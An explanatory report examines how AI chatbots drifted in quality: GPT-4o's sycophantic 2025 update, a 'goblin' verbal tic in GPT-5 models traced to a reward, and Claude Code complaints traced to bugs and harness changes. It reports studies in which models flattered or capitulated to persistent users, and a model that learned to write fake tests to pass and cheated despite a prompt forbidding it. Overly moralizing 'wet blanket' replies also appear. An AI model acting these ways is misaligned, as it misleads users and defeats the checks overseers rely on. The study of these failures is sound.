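It's possible that the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused most of the trouble by itself. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that the teams who examined the update found one cause, the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked. That each part had "looked beneficial individually" is weak evidence against this, because OpenAI had no release test that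 would have revealed a part's effect on sycophancy.

The April update was a single release that bundled several changes and altered the chatbot's behaviour within two days. If OpenAI's explanation is correct, it is an example of changes interacting rather than slowly accumulating.

There are signs that the sycophancy began building slightly before the April update. Soon after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. One of them was the March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI restored in the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, then its rolling baseline was already too flattering. Still, two updates are a very short series, and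 OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for either.

### Promises and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

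GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April update, so these figures don't measure how sycophantic that update was.

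OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the evaluation used the same or a similar scoring method, it has the same weakness as using thumbs ratings to judge a model trained on them. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a related worry, that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually produce a kind that people don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term.

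The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Anthropic has also reported progress, finding sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, so a lower sycophancy score can come with other problems.

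Current models are much less reliable when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. It used 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 with a stereotype, and counted how often each model ended up asserting the user's claim as true.

| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
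|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of these failures. The false-premise figures include 2 to 8 questions per model where the model didn't state the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and it agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users are this persistent, and giving in to an argument is a different fault from the unprompted praise GPT-4o gave in April 2025. Tang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether models have become better or worse at resisting this kind of pressure since then.

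## How a verbal habit grew across OpenAI's GPT-5 models

The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT's tone within two days. A more harmless habit grew over months in GPT-4o's successors, the GPT-5 models, which used "goblin" and "gremlin" as metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to one reward signal and gives enough detail for outsiders to check parts of the reasoning.

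*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs. A goblin in an answer about folklore would therefore not count. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users that fit this definition better, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

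### Growth from one release to the next

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

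That reaction is understandable, because a rare word can become several times more common and still be rare. A 175% rise multiplies a word's frequency by 2.75. OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for later models, but if two more rounds of training had the same effect, the total growth would be 2.75³, or about 21-fold. If the word started out in 1 of every 10,000 answers, it would appear in about 3, 8 and 21 of every 10,000 after successive rounds. Someone who read 1,000 answers from each version would find, on average, less than one goblin until the third round, and about two after it.

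Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reported complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again, found a connection to an optional personality called "Nerdy", and retired it in mid-March. Mentions dropped, but they rose again with GPT-5.5, released in April. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause.

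The goblin habit fits the idea of cumulative drift better than the GPT-4o update does, because it grew over several releases and a single "little goblin" doesn't bother users. But a 175% jump is large, though its effect on users was small.

### Tracing the habit to one reward

OpenAI created the Nerdy personality with a system prompt instructing the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output (66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7, compared with 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34). OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

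The prompt could explain some of this, but mentions also seemed to grow from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses reward signals. For each task, Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

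Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both invite goblins and earn high scores. But it doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and that playfulness may have earned the higher reward. Either way, reinforcement learning tends to make every feature of a high-scoring answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

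OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in ordinary chats. To find out why, it tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Equal proportional growth also explains how the problem could be everywhere and still look like a quirk of one personality. If mentions triple both with and without the prompt, a 78-fold difference between the two doesn't change.

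### What remains an inference

OpenAI describes the spread as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some high-scoring answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often as training continues. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and this makes goblins more likely still. If those examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns to mention goblins in ordinary chats.

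There is evidence for individual steps. OpenAI measured the reward's preference and the parallel rise with and without the prompt. It also searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", plus a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

The causal claim is weaker. Something else in the same training could have raised both rates, such as a second reward that favoured whimsical metaphors. Models can also come to overuse words without a nerdy persona. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of a Llama model from before and after training on human preferences, and considers that training the most plausible contributor to the later version's overused words. An ablation of the Nerdy reward would settle whether it caused the increase in goblins, but OpenAI's account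 reports none. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together, so even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which measure had worked.

The habit may have grown across releases without a feedback loop. If OpenAI used the same reward on each new model, each could have learned the habit separately, and more intensive reinforcement learning would have produced more mentions of goblins. The examples in GPT-5.5's data show that the habit could pass from older models to newer ones, but not how much of the growth happened that way.

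It's also hard to tell how large the last rise was. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 showed another increase over GPT-5.4 "even without" Nerdy, which could mean an increase over GPT-5.4's level before or after the personality was retired. If former Nerdy users went on to see goblins at the ordinary rate, the retirement would have cut total mentions by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 would then have needed nearly three times GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary chats to exceed the earlier level, while any increase in that rate would have been enough to exceed the later one.

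### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used small open models to recreate part of the problem. They generated answers under a prompt that combined the opening line of the Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always mention a goblin. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on these answers, each copy under a different system prompt.

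How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B that learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Training under three more distinctive prompts gave average rates of 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. When Zhao and colleagues trained with the Nerdy line as the prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points. Taken alone, this result counts against OpenAI's explanation, because a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there.

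Further results make OpenAI's account more plausible. Some models that had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt were then trained to do so under a distinctive prompt. Under other prompts, the share of their answers mentioning goblins rose from 46.4% to 68.0%. The same training hardly spread to other prompts when it started from a fresh model. If GPT-5.5 had picked up some of the habit from reused outputs, any further Nerdy training could have raised goblin mentions everywhere.

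The other result comes from reinforcement learning, which is closer than imitating examples to what OpenAI did. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose flawed scoring let the model pass by writing its own fake test. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a model has a default persona that also influences its behaviour in other roles, so training under a prompt that evokes something close to this default changes the shared part and spreads the habit. Across 120 fine-tuned models with four different habits, the further a training prompt was from the default in the model's internal activity, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation was fairly strong, averaging 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B,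 but they caution that distance doesn't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

### What the ban on goblins fixed

When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. It was too late to change the early training, so OpenAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders soon found the line. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who inferred from the line that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

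The instruction did not change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". The company gave no figures for mentions with and without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that the first people to notice the habit in GPT-5.5 were running the model through OpenClaw, an outside tool for delegating tasks to agents. One said the model couldn't stop calling bugs gremlins and goblins. If OpenClaw replaced Codex's instructions with its own, the model never received the ban.

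Experiments on using prompts to suppress learned habits have had mixed results. The ban on cheating had no effect on the programming model. In another test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until it accepted every harmful request they gave it. A prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut acceptance to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to confine a habit during training by penalising changes in how the model answers without a system prompt. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 6.1% of answers outside the training prompt, compared with 50.5% without it, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A similar penalty might have let OpenAI keep a nerdy personality without its side effects, though nobody has published a test of this on a model of GPT-5's size.

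### Whether training on a model's own outputs amplifies a habit

A model that copied its predecessor perfectly would show a habit as often as its predecessor did. For the habit to grow, something usually has to select for it. Suppose an answer that mentions a goblin is *w* times as likely to end up in the training data as one that doesn't. If *p* is the share of answers that mention a goblin, each round of training multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *w*. With *w* = 2 and a starting share of 1%, the share reaches 7% after three rounds, 24% after five and 91% after ten. Growth is nearly exponential while the habit is rare and slows as the share approaches 100%.

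The broadest test of such loops roughly fits this picture. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on the outputs of the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model's. Traits were amplified in 12 of 270 runs when models imitated documents written by their predecessors, and imitating chat answers gave similar results. Traits usually held steady or faded, and the exceptions were fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded to almost nothing when it had learned from 26.

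In preference training, by contrast, traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The model learned from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so every cycle selected for the trait. When Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the original model, growth mostly disappeared, and in the one configuration where it occurred, it stopped after the second cycle.

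OpenAI's loop included a reward that favoured mentions of goblins, so it is more like the preference experiment than plain imitation. The reused outputs may have done more to preserve the habit than to strengthen it. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether each GPT-5 model continued from its predecessor's weights, which seems to matter a good deal.

Roe and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that strong amplification usually made the models less coherent. One overly optimistic model came to answer mostly in emojis, which any developer would notice. Incoherence is probably a much weaker safeguard against a verbal tic, since an answer that mentions a goblin can still make perfect sense.

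### Loops that fade or level off

The results for gender bias are less consistent. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small model on 27,752 biographies written by people, then put it through five rounds of training on biographies written by models. Some runs continued from the previous round's weights, while others restarted from the same model each round. The model wrote biographies either by continuing the opening of a real one or by following three examples. The table shows how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women, with lower scores being better.

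| Chain | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing weights, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuing weights, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

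The gap widened in all four chains in the first round. After that, the chains moved in no common direction, and the swings between rounds were large enough that some of the movement may be noise. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect. That holds for the chains with real openings, but with three examples the restarted chain ended with the larger gap. The return to 13.5 isn't encouraging either, because a model can look fairer as it gets worse at everything, and this model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give.

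A feedback loop can also pull a system towards a middle level. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, fed a small model's outputs back to it as prompts for three generations, without retraining it. On their main measure, a low initial bias rose by 36%, from 0.080 to 0.109, and a high one fell by 26%, from 0.273 to 0.203. They infer that the model has a natural level of about 0.11 to 0.13. The evidence for a single level is weak, because the high-bias chain was still far above that range when the experiment ended, and a simpler count of stereotyped word pairs rose or stayed flat.

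### Habits that survive a word filter

As a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Such a filter may not catch everything, because a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one such trait for ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained a word and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next one. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation, then lost an average of about 10% of its value per generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth.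 The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The trait faded slowly in the three chains that Vo and colleagues ran, but it might fade faster in many others. They chose two of the starting models because unusually many of their outputs passed the filter. In a separate chain, the first model mostly answered in words, so little data passed the filter and the trait died out.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models completely stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving models, and adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the untouched model made it mention owls. A developer who only counted words without the default system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

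It's uncertain how much of this applies to the goblins. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original, which may or may not be true of successive GPT-5 versions. Vo and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and they cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights.

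## Claude's quality complaints of 2025 and 2026, traced to several separate changes

The goblins came from training, but a model can also seem to get worse while its weights stay the same, because the company has changed the servers that run it or the software around it. Anthropic has described two such episodes with its Claude models. In each, users complained for weeks about what looked like one general decline, and engineers eventually found three separate causes.

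### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Complaints began in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The earliest fault was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

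About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But the requests weren't independent, because routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. Some users therefore had long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

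On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one of the likely ones. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. It affected the larger models Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

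The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's TPU servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations. A patch from December 2024 had kept the bug from doing visible harm. Engineers had written the patch for a different problem, in which parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was the most probable. In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they fixed the precision problem and removed the patch, which they thought they no longer needed.

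The compiler bug was very hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and rolled back the code there on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

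These were ordinary software faults, and nothing accumulated slowly, though two of them involved interactions. The load-balancing change made the routing error up to 20 times as common, but would have been harmless without it. Removing the old patch would have been safe without the compiler bug.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next episode began in the product rather than on the servers. Claude Code consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, manages its context and runs its commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes didn't affect developers who connected their own software directly to the models.

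On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, the company restored the high default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

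This was only partly drift, because Anthropic knew it was giving up some quality for speed. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, which may be true of the weights, but anyone who kept the default got a somewhat weaker assistant. It's debatable how openly Anthropic made the change. Fortune (2026) wrote that it was made "quietly", but a spokesperson pointed out that it was in the changelog, the public list of updates, and Anthropic says a message inside the product explained it too.

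The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. During an active session, Anthropic caches the context it has already processed, which makes the next message cheaper to process. After a period of inactivity, it deletes the cache and has to process the whole context again for the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour and uses a large part of their usage limit on one message.

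To reduce this cost, Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Each clearing also made the next request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

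The last change was a length limit in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed on 20 April. The table shows which changes were in effect at each point.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

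Only the lower effort and the caching bug overlapped, for about 12 days. The length limit arrived six days after a new version of Claude Code fixed the caching bug, though anyone still running an old version could have had the bug for longer. Yet The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* says the three changes "combined" to create the drop in quality, and InfoQ's headline calls them overlapping. Even during the 12-day overlap, only people who resumed an idle session could have experienced both problems, and Anthropic hasn't published any measurement of their joint effect.

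All three changes were meant to make Claude Code faster or have it process less text, at some risk to quality. The Decoder links changes of this kind to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, while Anthropic says it wanted to reduce delays and help users stay within their limits. Either motive would keep producing changes that put quality at risk, but these losses accumulated only briefly because users complained and Anthropic reversed each change within five weeks.

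### A length limit that passed weeks of testing

The length limit shows how an operator's instructions can change a system's behaviour, although here the operator was also the developer. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, wrote more than its predecessor. This helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore told it to limit text between tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression.

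As the complaints continued, engineers ran further line-by-line ablations of the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether 3% means percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations is likely to turn up some drops by luck. With 20 independent evaluations that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The drop appeared in two models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Removing the line was also easy, so Anthropic didn't need to be very sure that it had caused the drop.

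The company doesn't explain why a word limit would make code worse. The text between tool calls may work as notes, since it stays in the context and Claude can use it later.

Removing one line of a prompt at a time measures that line's effect only when all the others are present. Anthropic says the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and this kind of ablation can miss combined effects. Suppose two lines both ask for brevity, and either one is enough to make the model skip a useful check. Removing either line alone changes nothing, so both look harmless until someone removes them together. Testing each line of a 50-line prompt takes 50 comparisons, and testing every pair takes another 1,225.

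Something similar may explain a dispute about the fix. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions about verbosity still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had reverted the change. The phrases the user complained about, such as "short and concise", aren't the word limits that Anthropic quoted, so the company may have removed the limits and left other requests for brevity in place. The user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ considers a validation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five different failures, so its success is weak evidence about any one line of the prompt.

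System prompts tend to grow, because adding a line is easy and nobody is sure which old ones still matter. @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン* describes September 2026 guidance from Anthropic, which warns that prompts collect instructions meant to make up for older models' weaknesses. Anthropic tested a tool for finding these instructions on a customer support benchmark, using six outdated prompts that each contained one typical fault. On average, cleaning up the prompts reduced costs by 14.6% and raised accuracy by 5.3%. Because Anthropic put only one fault in each prompt, the test doesn't show how much harm several faults do together, as they would in a real prompt.

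Even good prompting advice can become outdated. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7 suggested telling the model to think carefully when it had to run at low effort. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the company now suggests chat applications drop such lines for Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's own test, replies started sooner without the line and showed "no clear decline" in quality.

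### Why it took weeks to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating the 2026 complaints in early March, about when the lower effort default took effect, and fixed the last problem on 20 April. The investigation was difficult partly because a product with many users always gets some complaints about quality, and partly because different faults affected different people at different times. A user who had just resumed an old session and one who had worked without a break could give accurate but conflicting accounts of the same version.

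In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline at first, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing error also initially affected too few requests to change the average much. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would lower the overall success rate by only 0.16 points, while a rate of 16% would lower it by 3.2. Anthropic also wasn't testing its production systems continuously, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

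The caching bug was especially hard to find. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One affected how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public build. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

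The caching bug had passed reviews by people and by software, and several kinds of automated test, before release. The year before, in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the developer Mike Hearn had noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and complained that Anthropic planned to rely on more evaluations instead. Unit tests may well have helped with the compiler bug, but they didn't stop the caching bug, which arose from the way several parts of the system worked together.

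Anthropic later ran its own code review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but one known bug is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the tool would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

Frequent releases added to the confusion. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April, and the version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between the caching fix and the removal of the length limit. Almost any increase in complaints would have followed a recent update.

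In both cases, engineers relied heavily on users' reports to find the causes, especially reports with specific examples they could reproduce. Many users felt that nobody was listening. Fortune reported on 24 April that some had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" caused by the harness, not the models.

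### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic is an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* says it was filed on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 April. A full version posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, states that Claude wrote the analysis from that user's logs, which ran from 30 January to 1 April.

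The logs show that Claude increasingly edited code without first reading it.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The postmortem confirms that something was wrong in March, but not that it began in February. Most of the drop in the number of files Claude read per edit came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The number fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, and was 2.5 in the week of 2 March.

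The audit also estimates how much Claude reasoned. Anthropic gradually hid the reasoning from users' logs from early March, so the estimates rely on the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning, which had closely tracked the block's length while both were visible. The typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 from 12 March. The audit's summary says the decline in quality matches the hiding of the reasoning "precisely", but by its own estimates most of the reduction in reasoning came before Anthropic began hiding it.

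The estimate also doesn't show a further fall after 4 March. The user may have already chosen an effort level, so that the new default made no difference, or the estimate may not be accurate enough to show a fall. The audit provides little evidence about the other two changes, because it ends a week after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the length limit took effect. InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms closely match all three causes, but that can't be true of the length limit.

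Another cause may have started in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The new model might read less before editing. The user also ran more sessions at a time, from one to three in February to between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. A person supervising that many agents probably gives each one less guidance.

Some of the audit's most striking numbers are weak evidence. A script that stopped Claude from quitting early, triggered by phrases such as "good stopping point", fired 173 times from 8 to 25 March and never before. But the user added each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count of zero may only mean that the script was new. The audit also reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, but it counts only 1,498 requests for February against 5,608 prompts from the user. A prompt normally produces at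 least one request, so the February log is almost certainly incomplete.

A fourth cause may have been adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny, examined five transcripts from another user. Every request had used high effort, but Claude had invented facts, such as the version of a payment company's software interface, on turns where it hadn't reasoned at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who supplied the transcripts still got poor results. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it's unclear whether Anthropic ruled it out or considered it a separate problem.

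### Promised remedies and later incidents

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous testing on production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Those steps were a sensible response to faulty servers, but they would have done less against the problems of 2026, because a test that sends requests straight to the model bypasses Claude Code's settings, system prompt and handling of old sessions.

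The 2026 remedies are closer to the product. Anthropic said it would:

- have more employees use the exact public build of Claude Code
- test every change to its system prompt with a broad set of evaluations for each model, and continue line-by-line ablations
- restrict instructions written for one model to that model
- introduce changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a waiting period and more evaluations

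A gradual rollout is particularly useful because it lets engineers run an A/B test, but the result depends on what they measure. OpenAI found this when users in its test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update liked the flattery.

The default effort changed again with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which runs at medium effort by default, while Opus 5 used high. This time Anthropic documented the change and, as Search Engine Journal reports, said that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort in coding and knowledge work. An application that switches to Opus 5.5 without setting an effort level will get the lower setting, so its developer would need to test whether Anthropic's claim holds for the application's own tasks.

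Other incidents have made it harder for users to tell what is causing the problems they see. When Anthropic launched the model Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden restrictions to stop people from using it to develop rival models. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew them after two days and admitted it had been wrong not to tell users. The restrictions were deliberate, so they weren't drift, but a user whose research tasks suddenly went badly couldn't have known that. In November, Anthropic offered subscribers a free reset of their usage limits after fixing faults that had overcounted their use. According to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026), the company didn't disclose how long the faults had lasted or how many accounts they had affected.

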